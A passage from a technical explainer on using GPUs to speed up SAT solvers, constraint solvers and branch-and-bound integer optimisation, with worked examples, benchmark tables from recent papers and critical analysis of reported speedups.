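GPAP could also help ordinary solvers with probing. To probe a literal, a solver assumes it is true and propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, the literal must be false in every solution. Each probe is independent, so the GPU can run thousands at a time. GPAP-S already does this to simplify a formula before sampling. Nadel and colleagues released GPAP as a library and expect solver developers to use it for such tasks. They haven't measured how much it would speed up a complete solver, and the gain depends on how much time the solver spends probing.

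### Turning clauses into arithmetic

TurboSAT, NVIDIA's solver, avoids propagation on the GPU altogether. As the four-variable example showed, it counts the true literals in each clause with a matrix multiplication. To improve a candidate, it needs a score that changes smoothly. The natural score is the smallest count in any clause, since a candidate solves the formula once that number is at least one. But the minimum ignores changes in all the other clauses, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a weighted average:

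score = Σ R × e^(−τR) / Σ e^(−τR)

R is the count for each clause, and a larger τ puts more weight on the lowest counts. The failed candidate from the earlier example has counts of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Its score is 0.61 with τ = 1 and 0.02 with τ = 5, which is close to the true minimum of 0. The GPU improves the candidates by following the slope of this score.

*GaloisSAT* (whose authors include three of TurboSAT's) scores each clause with a product instead:

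clause value = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)(1 − s3)

Each s is 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false. The clause's value is 1 when at least one literal is true. Fractions would distort this value. For example, two half-true literals would give 0.75, which no real assignment can produce. GaloisSAT therefore evaluates clauses using only true and false values, and uses fractions only to calculate the slope. It also splits long clauses into clauses of three literals so that every thread does the same calculation.

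Some constraints, such as "exactly one of these 40 variables is true", are awkward to write as clauses. *Accelerated Fourier SAT* (Christopher and Gretton, 2026) describes AFSAT, a GPU solver that handles them directly. It represents true as −1 and false as 1, so the constraint that exactly one of two variables is true becomes their product, which is −1 when the constraint holds and 1 when it fails. AFSAT also allows values between −1 and 1, so the GPU can use the slope to guide its search. For longer constraints, AFSAT uses a Fourier transform to evaluate the corresponding formula quickly.

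AFSAT needs FP64 arithmetic, which NVIDIA cut back on the B300. With n variables in a constraint, the intermediate products can grow as large as 2^n, but an FP64 number has only about 53 bits of precision. The search starts to fail when a constraint has 48 variables. The number of searches completed per second peaked when the candidates took up only 0.1% to 1% of the GPU's memory, roughly twice the size of its cache. Throughput scaled almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, because the candidates don't communicate.

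The GPU solver AFSAT was at least as fast as its GPU predecessor, FastFourierSAT, on random counting constraints and a problem based on parity. Christopher and Gretton didn't compare it with a CPU solver, so these results don't show whether a GPU is the better choice. AFSAT also can't prove that a formula has no solution.

### What the headline speedups measure

Dai and colleagues tested TurboSAT on the 179 formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition that are known to have solutions, and report an average speedup of 27.3 times. On one formula with 550 variables, the CPU solver CaDiCaL took 1,245 seconds, while TurboSAT took 4.8 seconds, 3.9 of them on the GPU. On another, with 8.5 million clauses, CaDiCaL ran out of time after two hours, while TurboSAT finished in 51 seconds.

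The 27.3 is an average of the speedups on individual formulas, so a few very large speedups can dominate it. If nine formulas gain nothing and a tenth runs 258 times faster, the average speedup is 26.7. The competition's measure, PAR-2, is the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. TurboSAT improved this score from 2,228 seconds to 972, or 2.3 times. Most of the improvement came from solving 165 formulas within the 5,000-second limit, 22 more than CaDiCaL. Removing the 10,000-second penalty from 22 formulas lowers the average by 1,229 seconds.

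A bigger problem is that CaDiCaL runs on a single CPU thread, while TurboSAT could use up to two B200 GPUs and 141 CPU threads in the experiments. One of those threads always ran plain CaDiCaL on the original formula, so TurboSAT could hardly do worse than CaDiCaL alone.

GaloisSAT has the same weakness. Its PAR-2 speedup over the sequential solver Kissat is 8.41× on formulas with a solution and 1.29× on formulas without one. GaloisSAT used two A100 GPUs, with 100 CPU threads for the first group and 128 for the second, while Kissat used one thread.

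Neither paper reports what the extra CPU threads would have achieved without the GPU. This matters because sequential solvers can take very different times on the same formula after a small change, such as a different first guess. Running 100 varied copies and stopping at the first solution can therefore give a large speedup even without a GPU. GaloisSAT fixes only 0.05% of the variables before the CPU search starts, or five in a formula of 10,000. In a test of its starting points, 79% led to a solution, 6% could not be extended to one, and most of the rest ran out of time. But random values for five variables might often be compatible with a solution too.

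### CPU-only parallel solvers

The fairest comparison is with solvers designed for many CPU cores. In most of these, each core runs its own CDCL search on the whole formula, and the cores regularly exchange the clauses they learn. When one core learns a clause from a contradiction, the others can use that clause to avoid repeating the same contradiction.

The 2024 competition included such solvers, and Painless won its parallel track. *PL-PRS-BVA-KISSAT in SAT Competition 2024* (Saoudi, Lejemble et al., 2024) describes a Painless entry that runs many variants of Kissat and shares clauses between them. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, each parallel solver ran on one Amazon cloud machine with 64 virtual cores (32 physical). The table combines results from *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser et al., 2024) with those from the two GPU papers. The time limit was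 5,000 seconds for all results.

| Solver | Hardware | Solved, of 179 with a solution | Solved, of 214 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat, in the competition | 1 CPU thread | 153 | 153 |
| Painless, in the competition | 32 CPU cores | 174 | 180 |
| CaDiCaL, in the TurboSAT tests | 1 CPU thread | 143 | not tested |
| TurboSAT | Up to 2 GPUs and 141 CPU threads | 165 | cannot prove |
| Kissat, in the GaloisSAT tests | 1 CPU thread | 157 | 167 |
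| GaloisSAT with Kissat | 2 GPUs and 100 or 128 CPU threads | 179 | 178 |

Painless solved nine more formulas than TurboSAT with less than a quarter as many CPU cores and no GPU. GaloisSAT did better on formulas with a solution, solving all 179, but solved two fewer of those without one. GaloisSAT's test machine seems to have been faster than the competition's sequential one, since plain Kissat also solved 18 more formulas on it. Small differences between the rows therefore don't mean much.

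GaloisSAT also benefited from having the formulas sorted beforehand by whether they had a solution, which let it use all its threads in the right mode. A user who doesn't know whether a solution exists would have to run both modes at once, with about half the threads in each. Even with the sorting, combining its scores for all 393 formulas gives an average PAR-2 of about 1,209 seconds, a 1.8-fold improvement on Kissat's 2,131 on the same machine. In the competition, Painless scored 1,398 and Kissat 2,788, a twofold improvement, though on different machines.

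These results don't rule out a benefit from the GPU. TurboSAT's threads share no clauses, and its version of CaDiCaL was weaker than the solvers inside Painless. Good starting values from a GPU might help a solver that shares clauses. Running Painless with and without them on the same CPUs would test this.

CPU solvers have kept improving. MallobSat, from the research group SAtRes in Karlsruhe, won the parallel track of the 2025 SAT Competition. According to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), most of the solver's threads run almost identical copies of Kissat that differ only in their random seeds and starting values. *MallobSat* (2024) had already found that even identical programs work well in parallel if they import different clauses at different times. Much of MallobSat's performance therefore comes from exchanging clauses rather than from running a variety of solvers.

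The next table gives the winning results from July 2026, as listed in SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). MallobSat is the SAT-solving part of a larger system, Mallob.

| 2026 track | Winner | CPU cores | Time limit | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | Mallob | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | Mallob | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

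The extra cores find answers sooner but use much more computing. The sequential solver can use up to 5,000 core-seconds (cores multiplied by time) per formula, the 32-core version 32,000 and the 800-core version 160,000. With five times the core-second limit of the 32-core version, the 800-core version solved one more formula. An earlier solver, HordeSat, was even less efficient. Schreiber and Sanders (2024) report in *MallobSat* that its median speedup on 2,048 cores was 13, or 0.6% of perfect scaling.

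A company with thousands of formulas to check usually makes the best use of a large CPU by running a separate sequential solver on each core. Amazon's engineers told the 2024 organisers that solvers tend to perform best when each physical core runs only one. A parallel solver, with or without a GPU, is worth using mainly when someone needs the answer to one hard formula quickly.

### Why it is harder to prove that no solution exists

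GaloisSAT achieved a speedup of 8.41× on problems that had a solution, but only 1.29× on problems that had none. The main reason is that the whole search ends once any thread finds a solution, but if there is no solution, every part of the search has to finish.

Suppose 100 threads start from different guesses, and each has a 10% chance of finding a solution within a minute. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. Now suppose a program splits a formula with no solution into 128 parts, each with a 99% chance of finishing within an hour. The program needs every part to finish before it can give an answer. If the chances are independent, that happens within the hour only 28% of the time. Even if only one part is slow, the other 127 threads sit idle until it finishes.

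Splitting can also multiply the work. Suppose the contradiction in a formula doesn't involve a variable b. If one thread takes b as true and another takes it as false, both have to find the same proof, and the second thread saves no time. Splitting on seven such variables would produce 128 copies of the same job. GaloisSAT uses the GPU to choose the seven variables whose values look most uncertain. When the researchers picked the variables arbitrarily instead, the program did worse than one that didn't split the formula.

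Gradient methods can't replace clause learning because they can't prove that a formula has no solution. They can find a solution by luck, which can then be checked by substituting the values. Proving that none exists means ruling out every assignment, and the practical way to do that is to learn clauses until they contradict each other.

Sharing learned clauses helps solvers prove that a formula has no solution. Painless solved 21 more formulas with a solution than sequential Kissat in the same competition, and 27 more without one. GaloisSAT, which doesn't share clauses between its threads, solved 22 more with a solution and 11 more without one than Kissat in its own tests. The hardware and solvers differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits how the two programs work. In 2025, MallobSat came first on formulas without a solution and second on those with one.

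Parallel proofs are also harder to check. Chip designers and mathematicians often want a record of every learned clause so that a separate program can confirm the result. If hundreds of threads use each other's clauses, that record has to combine all their work. In 2026, SAtRes presented a format that lets many processors write and check the proof in parallel. The group also entered a version of Mallob that checks its reasoning as it runs, but it used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat and performed significantly worse overall.

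### Moving simplification to the GPU

Besides guessing and propagating, solvers pause to simplify the formula, and this work is easier to run in parallel. One common step removes a variable. If x appears only in the clauses "x or a" and "not x or b", the solver can replace both with "a or b". Any solution of the new formula also solves the old one once x is given a suitable value. A GPU can remove many variables at once, as long as no two of them share a clause.

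ParaFROST, developed by Muhammad Osama, Anton Wijs and Armin Biere, does this on the GPU and leaves the CDCL search on the CPU. It also uses the GPU to delete redundant clauses and reclaim their memory.

How much faster simplification helps depends on the formula. If simplification takes 10% of a solver's time, making it instant speeds up the solver by a factor of only 1.11, by Amdahl's law. The gain can be larger if a faster simplifier has time to remove more variables, since the CPU then has a smaller formula to search. But *GaloisSAT* points out that the CPU still does nearly all the work on hard formulas that don't simplify much.

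A GPU can also help select which clauses parallel solvers should exchange. Such designs keep watched literals on the CPU, where they work best. Such designs are easier to add to an existing solver than a new search method is, but the CPU search still limits the speedup.

### A whole constraint solver on the GPU

By contrast, Talbot's solver Turbo, described in *A GPU-based Constraint Programming Solver* (2026), runs both propagation and backtracking on the GPU. It grew out of a proof of concept in *A Variant of Concurrent Constraint Programming on GPU* (2022). At that time, an earlier GPU constraint solver, NVIDIOSO, still relied on the CPU for backtracking.

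Constraint programming is related to SAT, but its variables can be whole numbers. Propagation narrows each variable's range. For example, if x + y = 10 and x is between 0 and 3, then y must be between 7 and 10. If some ranges still contain several values, the solver splits one of them and searches both halves.

Real problems contain many kinds of constraint, which would make the threads in a warp run different instructions. Turbo breaks every constraint into small ones with three variables each, using only eight operators. For example, "x1 + x2 ≤ 5" becomes "t = x1 + x2", with an upper limit of 5 on t. Each small constraint takes 16 bytes, so the GPU can load 32 of them in four memory transfers. Turbo also sorts them by operator, so that neighbouring threads usually run the same instructions.

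In a test on 20 problems, this layout let the GPU explore 103,000 nodes per second, compared with 15,000 when it stored the original constraints as trees. But the conversion gives the typical problem about 4.7 times as many variables and 4.5 times as many constraints, and the solver has to go through them more than twice as often before the ranges stop changing.

Memory was again the main limit on parallelism. Giving each thread its own subproblem would take an average of 68 gigabytes on an H100 just to store the variables' ranges. Turbo therefore assigns each subproblem to a block of 256 threads, which propagate its constraints together. This reduces the average to 264 megabytes, but the GPU then works on only a few hundred subproblems at once.

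Turbo uses each subproblem's number as directions for reaching it, so it doesn't need to store a list of subproblems. Written in binary, subproblem 2 is 010, which means left, right, left from the top of the search tree. A block that needs work takes the next number and follows the path. If it finds a contradiction after "left, right", it can skip both 010 and 011, and the next subproblem is 100. Following these paths takes only 0.01% of the solving time.

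Talbot tested Turbo on problems from the 2024 MiniZinc Challenge, an annual competition for constraint solvers, with a 20-minute limit per problem. The CPU solvers ran on a 64-core AMD processor. The table shows how often each side found the better answer.

| CPU solver | Threads | Turbo better | CPU solver better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choco | 1 | 23% | 29% |
| OR-Tools | 1 | 11% | 58% |
| Choco | 64 | 6% | 72% |
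| OR-Tools | 64 | 0% | 82% |

Turbo, running on an H100 that cost about $26,000 in 2025, was slightly behind Choco on one CPU core and well behind OR-Tools on one core. The equal-cost speedup is far below one, although Turbo found better answers than sequential OR-Tools on 11% of the problems.

Much of the gap probably comes from the algorithm. To fit the GPU, Turbo leaves out most of what modern constraint solvers rely on, including learning from contradictions and restarting the search. OR-Tools, by contrast, combines constraint programming with SAT techniques. Turbo also doesn't distribute work very evenly. On 26 problems, some blocks had run out of subproblems by the end, leaving an average of 85% of blocks idle.

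Newer GPUs speed up the search. Turbo explored 212,000 nodes per second on a V100 and 458,000 on an H100, a 2.2-fold increase with 1.65 times as many cores. The H100 also has more fast memory in each multiprocessor, so more problems fit in it. Talbot thinks a better order of propagation could roughly double the number of nodes per second. When he tried scheduling propagation dynamically, it needed fewer steps but took longer overall, because choosing the next step took more time than the reduction in steps saved.

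## Can GPUs speed up exact optimisation by branch and bound?

GPUs can speed up branch and bound a great deal when thousands of subproblems share the same data and approximate bounds are enough to discard most of them. CPU solvers are still faster on general integer problems, mainly because the simplex method can start from the solution to one subproblem and solve the next in a few steps.

### One branching by hand

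Suppose a workshop makes two products that earn 4 and 3 per unit, and each uses up two scarce materials. If x1 and x2 are the quantities, the problem is to maximise 4x1 + 3x2, subject to these limits:

- 2x1 + x2 ≤ 7
- 2x1 + 4x2 ≤ 13
- x1 and x2 are whole numbers, zero or more

Branch and bound first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easier problem called the linear relaxation. The best solution to the relaxation is x1 = 2.5 and x2 = 2, worth 16. Every whole-number plan is also allowed in the relaxation, so no whole-number plan can be worth more than 16.

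Since x1 can't be 2.5, the program splits the problem in two and solves each relaxation.

| Subproblem | x1 | x2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 14.75 |
| x1 ≥ 3 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The second answer consists of whole numbers, so the workshop can earn 15. No plan in the first subproblem can earn more than 14.75, so the program discards that subproblem without working out what x2 should be. The best plan is therefore x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. A real problem may have 100,000 variables and need millions of these subproblems, called nodes, each with its own relaxation.

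### Why the simplex method is hard to beat

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it nearly always has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. With two variables, a corner is a point where the boundaries of two constraints meet. The simplex method, which George Dantzig published in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner by swapping one of the constraints that define the corner for another, a step called a pivot.

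The first answer, (2.5, 2), uses up both materials. Adding x1 ≥ 3 swaps the second material's limit for x1 = 3 and moves the answer to (3, 1). Adding x1 ≤ 2 instead swaps the first material's limit for x1 = 2 and moves the answer to (2, 2.25). Each subproblem takes a single pivot. On a large problem, solving a relaxation from scratch may take many thousands of pivots, but restarting from the parent node's answer often takes only a few.

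GPUs do little to speed up the simplex method, because each pivot depends on the one before and requires solving a set of sparse equations that offers little parallel work. The main alternative on CPUs, the interior-point or barrier method, takes a small number of computationally heavy steps through the inside of the feasible region. Those steps run well on many cores, but the method benefits much less than simplex from starting with the solution to a similar problem.

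### PDLP and its price updates

PDLP, which David Applegate and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a first-order method. It needs no pivots and solves no sets of equations. For the workshop, it would keep a quantity for each product and a price for each material, and update them in turn:

new x = max(0, x + η(c − Aᵀp))

new p = max(0, p + σ(A(2 × new x − x) − b))

Here x holds the quantities, p the prices, c the earnings (4 and 3) and b the amounts of material (7 and 13). A is the matrix of material use, Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped, and η and σ are step sizes. The first line increases the quantity of any product that earns more than its materials cost at current prices. The second raises the price of any material that the plan would overuse and lowers the price of any that would be left over. It uses a plan slightly beyond the new one, because otherwise the quantities and prices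 can keep cycling without settling.

With both step sizes at 0.2 and everything starting at zero, the first three steps raise the quantities to (0.8, 0.6), (1.6, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.8). On the third step, the plan being checked, (3.2, 2.4), would use 8.8 units of the first material. That material's price therefore rises to 0.2 × (8.8 − 7) = 0.36, and the second material's price rises to 0.6. Production then grows more slowly. The quantities gradually settle at 2.5 and 2, and the prices at 5/3 and 1/3.

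Almost all the work is multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, so a GPU's memory bandwidth determines the speed. Recent versions also pull each step back towards an earlier point, called the anchor, and move the anchor when the error has fallen far enough.

The weakness of PDLP is accuracy. Simplex finishes at a corner, while PDLP only gets closer and closer to the answer and stops when the error is below a chosen tolerance. In branch and bound, a small error in the prices can be expensive. For the subproblem x1 ≤ 2, the correct price of the second material is 0.75. Suppose PDLP stops at 0.8. Those prices still give a valid bound, because

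4x1 + 3x2 ≤ 0.8 × (2x1 + 4x2) + 2.4 × x1 ≤ 0.8 × 13 + 2.4 × 2 = 15.2

But 15.2 is more than the 15 already found, so the program must split the subproblem again instead of discarding it. A program that calculates its bounds this way never discards the best answer, but it may search many more subproblems.

### How good GPU linear programming is now

The newest version of PDLP is an October 2026 solver from MIT. In *H-PDLP*, Lu and Tang (2026) tested it on 383 relaxations from MIPLIB 2017, a public collection of integer problems, and on 49 harder linear programs collected by the mathematician Hans Mittelmann. Each GPU solver had one H100 and each CPU solver had 16 cores. The table gives results after the same program simplified every problem. The averages limit the effect of a few very slow problems and count unsolved problems as taking the full time limit.

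| Solver | Tolerance | MIPLIB: solved of 383 | Average seconds | Mittelmann: solved of 49 | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, dual simplex (CPU) | 10⁻⁶ | 369 | 13.0 | 42 | 485 |
| Gurobi, barrier (CPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 368 | 8.8 | 45 | 50 |
| MOSEK, interior point (CPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 382 | 7.9 | 43 | 171 |
| H-PDLP (GPU) | 10⁻⁴ | 383 | 1.1 | 49 | 6.7 |
| H-PDLP (GPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 382 | 4.0 | 47 | 22 |

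The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK define their tolerances differently, so equal tolerance values don't mean exactly equal accuracy. The test also switched off the solvers' own simplification steps, which are part of what customers pay for.

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, H-PDLP was about twice as fast as the best CPU solver on each set. The CPU solvers used 16 cores, a third of one AMD processor, and an H100 costs several times as much as the whole processor. Someone with many linear programs to solve could therefore solve far more of them per dollar of hardware on CPUs. A GPU makes more sense for a single very large program. Gurobi's barrier method ran out of memory on some problems even with 128 gigabytes available, while H-PDLP never used more than 14 gigabytes of main memory, not counting the GPU's own memory.

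Branch and bound also produces subproblems with no solution, such as x1 ≥ 4 in the workshop example, and the solver has to recognise them. Earlier GPU solvers were unreliable at this. H-PDLP solves an enlarged problem whose answer contains either the best plan or a proof that there isn't one. Lu and Tang built a test set of 229 unsolvable relaxations from branch-and-bound trees and 105 problems whose value can grow without limit. After simplification, H-PDLP identified all 334 at the tighter tolerance, taking 2.1 seconds on average, while Gurobi's dual simplex identified 332, taking 3.0 seconds on average. At the looser tolerance, H-PDLP wrongly accepted an answer as optimal for 29 of the problems.

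These results show that first-order methods can now be accurate as well as fast. However, every solver started from scratch, while in a real search tree simplex would have started from the parent node's solution.

### Solving hundreds of relaxations together

The two subproblems in the workshop example have the same matrix A and differ only in one limit on x1. In a large search, a GPU can solve hundreds of such relaxations at once. It stores the subproblems' vectors as the columns of one matrix, so each PDLP step multiplies A by a matrix instead of a vector. The GPU then reads A once for the whole batch, which raises the arithmetic intensity.

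Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, including researchers from NVIDIA, built a solver on this idea in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026). On a scheduling problem from MIPLIB, ten multiplications by A and ten by Aᵀ took about 0.03 milliseconds in total for both 32 and 512 subproblems. Beyond 512, the time increased with batch size. The best batch size depends on the matrix and the GPU, so the solver times a few multiplications before it starts.

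The program updates all the subproblems together, using separate step sizes for each. When a subproblem finishes, the program moves its columns to the end of the matrix and stops updating them. It stores one shared list of limits and, for each subproblem, only the entry that differs.

### Strong branching

Batching suits a step called strong branching, which chooses the variable to split on. If 500 variables have fractional values, full strong branching solves 1,000 relaxations, rounding each variable up in one and down in another, and compares how much the bounds improve. Good choices can make the search tree much smaller, but the calculation takes so long that commercial and academic solvers test only some of the variables and stop each simplex run early.

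Blin and colleagues added batched strong branching to cuOpt, NVIDIA's open-source optimisation solver, and ran one full round at the top of the search tree on randomly generated problems from four families. The CPU version ran dual simplex on a 56-core Intel machine, restarting from the first relaxation's solution.

| Problem family | Speedup from using 64 CPU threads instead of 8 | Speedup of a B200 GPU over 8 CPU threads |
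|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.3× | 12× |
| Set covering | 2.5× | 34× |
| Maximum independent set | 2.6× | 81× |
| Facility location | 1.9× on the largest problem | 489× |

Eight threads use only a small part of the CPU. Compared with 64 threads, the GPU was about 5, 14 and 31 times faster on the first three problem families. If the GPU costs five times as much as the CPU, the speedups at equal cost are about 1, 3 and 6 times. The gain was much larger on facility location, where the relaxations had up to 240,000 variables. The largest problem took 215 seconds on 64 CPU threads and less than half a second on the GPU.

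The result was different on the more varied problems in MIPLIB 2017. In this test the CPU had 28 threads and used cuOpt's default method, which stops each simplex run after 200 pivots. Blin and colleagues list 11 problems on which an H100 was competitive, and the CPU was faster on all the others. Among those 11, the H100's speedup ranged from 0.6, which means it was slower than the CPU, to 1,252, where the time fell from 213 seconds to 0.2.

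The GPU does more work in this comparison because it solves each relaxation fully, which gives better scores for choosing a branching variable. It is unclear whether better scores save enough time later, because the published timings cover one round of strong branching rather than the full solve. By Amdahl's law, the gain will be small if that round is a small part of the solving time, unless the better choices also shrink the tree.

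### Bound tightening and its cost

Bound tightening tries to shrink the range of each variable before the search begins. In the workshop example, the largest x1 that the materials allow is 3.5, so a whole-number x1 can't be more than 3. The largest x2 is 3.25, so x2 can't be more than 3 either. This takes two linear programs per variable, all with the same limits but different objectives.

An error in a variable's new range could exclude the best solution, a risk that doesn't arise when the solver is only ranking variables for strong branching. Blin and colleagues therefore used a tighter tolerance, widened each new range by a safety margin, and ignored very small improvements. On 20 problems from checking the behaviour of neural networks, a B200 GPU took 14.8 seconds on average, compared with 380 seconds for Gurobi's dual simplex on one CPU thread. The average speedup was 25.7 times.

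That is the same as 26 CPU cores working with perfect efficiency. The machine with the B200 cost $5.29 an hour, so the break-even price is

5.29 / 25.7 ≈ $0.21 per core per hour

If cores rent for five cents an hour, $5.29 would pay for 106 of them, and the GPU's equal-cost speedup would be about 0.24. The cores wouldn't be perfectly efficient when sharing a single problem, as the strong branching tests showed, but someone with many problems could run a separate one on each core. The GPU also did slightly less work, because it reached its limit of 100,000 steps on every problem and left 2% to 25% of the linear programs unfinished. The main reason to use a GPU for bound tightening is to get an answer in 15 seconds instead of several minutes.

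### Running the whole tree in batches

Some programs go further and process the nodes of the search tree in batches. The clearest successes are in sparse regression, which predicts an outcome from a small number of measurements. For example, a hospital might want the best formula that uses only 10 of 1,000 test results. Each node marks some test results as used, some as unused and the rest as undecided. All nodes use the same table of patient data, so a GPU can process them efficiently in batches.

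In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026), the CPU keeps the tree and selects a batch of open nodes. The GPU calculates a bound for each node, rounds the fractional answers to get usable formulas, and picks the next measurement to branch on. The nodes have different numbers of undecided measurements, which would normally cause divergence, so the program adds dummy entries to make every column the same length. A standard GPU sorting routine can then handle the batch.

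The baseline in the next table, OKGLM, also computes its bounds on a GPU, but it processes one node at a time and leaves the other steps to the CPU. The comparison therefore shows the effect of batching nodes and moving those steps to the GPU, rather than the advantage of a GPU over a CPU. Linear regression predicts a number, and logistic regression predicts a yes or no.

| Problem | OKGLM: nodes | Seconds | Batched: nodes | Seconds |
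|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 500 measurements | 8,409 | 1,065 | 6,089 | 22 |
| Linear, 4,000 measurements | 451 | 87 | 565 | 17 |
| Logistic, 4,000 measurements | 25,477 | 10,361 | 26,861 | 80 |
| Logistic, 500 measurements | 45,117 | unfinished at 10,800 | 3,763,479 | 4,348 |
| Logistic, 90,000 measurements, very small tree | 11 | 19 | 11 | 34 |

On the hardest problem, the batched program processed 866 nodes per second and OKGLM about four. The last problem had only 11 nodes to process, and batching slowed the search. Increasing the batch size stopped helping at about 1,000 nodes for linear regression and 33,000 for logistic regression, partly because the tree didn't always have enough open nodes to fill a larger batch.

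Batching can also cause search overhead. On problems that both programs finished, the batched one visited between 38% fewer and 46% more nodes. The programs also choose their branches differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of batching, but the overhead is clearly small compared with the gain in speed. As with A*, a program that takes the nodes with the best bounds first wastes little work on a large tree, because it would have to process most of the nodes in each batch anyway.

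A second project makes it easier to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the algorithm. In *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026) ran the same method on an A100 GPU and on a CPU, processing one node at a time. The GPU was 5 to 35 times faster, with the biggest gains on the biggest problems. They list 20 cores but only four threads for the CPU runs, so the baseline may not have used all the allocated cores.

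The GPU's advantage is smaller against L0BnB, an earlier CPU program that adjusts one coefficient at a time and skips those that don't need changing. This works well on a CPU but gives a GPU little to do in parallel. With 10,000 samples and 100,000 measurements, Lucas and colleagues' program took 257 seconds on the GPU and 8,911 on the CPU, while L0BnB took 1,514. The GPU was therefore 35 times faster than the same method on a CPU, but only six times faster than L0BnB.

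Those times don't include batching across nodes. With 100 nodes in a batch, the program processed more than 25 times as many nodes per second on problems with 100,000 measurements, and needed only 62% more GPU memory because the nodes share one copy of the data. Lucas and colleagues believe this gain in speed far outweighs the search overhead. If most of it carries over to complete solutions, the equal-cost speedup on hard problems would be well above one.

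The CPU is still faster on easy problems. When only five measurements affected the outcome, the CPU program L0BnB finished in 1.4 seconds and the GPU program took 19. With 15 such measurements, L0BnB took 3,017 seconds and the GPU program took 364.

### GPU heuristics for finding good solutions

Many users need a good plan within minutes and don't need proof that it's the best. Solvers find such plans with heuristics. These also help the exact search, because finding a good plan early lets the search discard more nodes.

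The feasibility pump, a common heuristic, alternates between rounding and repairing. In the workshop example, rounding (2.5, 2) up gives (3, 2), which needs too much of both materials. The nearest allowed point is (2.5, 2) again, so the pump loops. A local search can break the loop by changing one variable at a time. Reducing x2 from 2 to 1 gives (3, 1), the best plan.

Çördük, Sielski and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming*, describe how cuOpt combines these methods on a GPU, using PDLP to do the repairs approximately. They ran each program for ten minutes on each of 240 MIPLIB problems. The gap is the average difference from the best possible value, counting a problem as 100% if the program found no solution.

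| Method | Problems with a solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local search (Local-MIP) on a CPU | 189 | 46% |
| Local search on an H100 | 205 | 41% |
| cuOpt's full combination on an H100 | 221 | 22% |

Moving the local search to a GPU reduced the gap by five percentage points, and adding the other methods reduced it by another 19. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining methods, although the GPU may make that combination fast enough to use. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU was an AMD model from 2019.

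The most recent comparison, which includes Gurobi, is in *PaNGEA* (Pauphilet and Wu, 2026). Their program uses a GPU to try several simplified versions of a problem at once. Each version fixes some of the variables, for example by copying 90% of the values from the best solution so far. The program then solves the relaxations, runs a local search on each version and keeps the most promising ones. They tested it for five minutes per problem on 50 problems from a 2026 competition and 233 from MIPLIB.

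| Method | Gap, competition problems | Gap, MIPLIB |
|---|---|---|
| PaNGEA on an H100, with one CPU thread | 27% | 24% |
| PaNGEA without the CPU thread | 49% | 33% |
| Local-MIP on a CPU | 45% | 39% |
| Gurobi, set to look for good solutions | 20% | 5% |

Gurobi did best on both the MIPLIB and the competition problems. Its lead was larger on MIPLIB, probably because solver companies have spent years tuning their software on those problems. PaNGEA also depends heavily on its single CPU thread, which runs a local search around the best solution found so far. Without that thread, PaNGEA did slightly worse than the CPU local search on the competition problems. The GPU runs many searches at once but takes fewer steps in each, so the CPU thread can explore one promising area more deeply.

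Larger batches weren't always better either. The program did best when it kept four simplified problems between rounds. Keeping 16 was worse than keeping one, because every round had to wait for its slowest problem.

### The sceptics' case

Some optimisation experts doubt that first-order GPU methods will help much with integer programming. Blin and colleagues, citing a 2024 talk by Gurobi co-founder Edward Rothberg, summarise the reasons: interior-point methods already solve the first relaxation well on CPUs, simplex restarts are extremely hard to beat after that, and moving data between the CPU and GPU at every node adds further delay.

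The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from an experiment by Pauphilet and Wu, who ran a branch-and-bound search on the GPU alongside PaNGEA, using an older GPU version of PDLP to solve the relaxations. Batching the two programs' relaxations together increased PDLP steps per second by 63%, but just 12% of the branch-and-bound relaxations were solved or proved infeasible before time ran out. The rest gave weak bounds, and the search discarded an average of only 86 nodes per problem.

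H-PDLP would probably finish more of them, since it is faster and better at recognising unsolvable problems. But it took an average of four seconds on MIPLIB relaxations at the tighter tolerance, which is far too long for each node of a million-node search. Batching would have to cut the time per node by a factor of thousands to match a simplex restart that takes a few milliseconds. Settling the question would require comparing a complete GPU-based solver with Gurobi on general integer problems, which none of these studies does.

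### Problems that suit each kind of hardware

GPUs are most likely to speed up branch and bound when the search doesn't need precise answers from its relaxations. Checking a neural network for safety, for example, means finding out whether any allowed input can produce a dangerous output, so a rough bound is enough if it rules that out. Guan, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *B³-PWL* that the leading program for this, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds layer by layer through the network instead of solving a linear program at each node. It runs almost the entire search on the GPU.

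Their own program handles a harder case, in which costs follow a line with several bends, as the fuel cost of a power station might. Each node limits some variables to a few of the line's segments. The program solves the relaxations in batches on the GPU, even though their matrices differ once each has been simplified. On 43 problems it was on average 9.25 times faster than cuOpt, which solves the relaxations in its main search tree with CPU simplex. It also outperformed the open-source CPU solvers SCIP and HiGHS on a set of power-station problems. This is the best evidence so far that PDLP can solve the relaxations throughout a whole search, though Blin and colleagues acknowledge that cuOpt is less developed than commercial solvers such as Gurobi.

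The heuristic PaNGEA did better on average than Gurobi on problems with more than three times as many constraints as variables. It changes one variable at a time, so problems with many variables take many steps, but the GPU can update all the constraints affected by each change in parallel.

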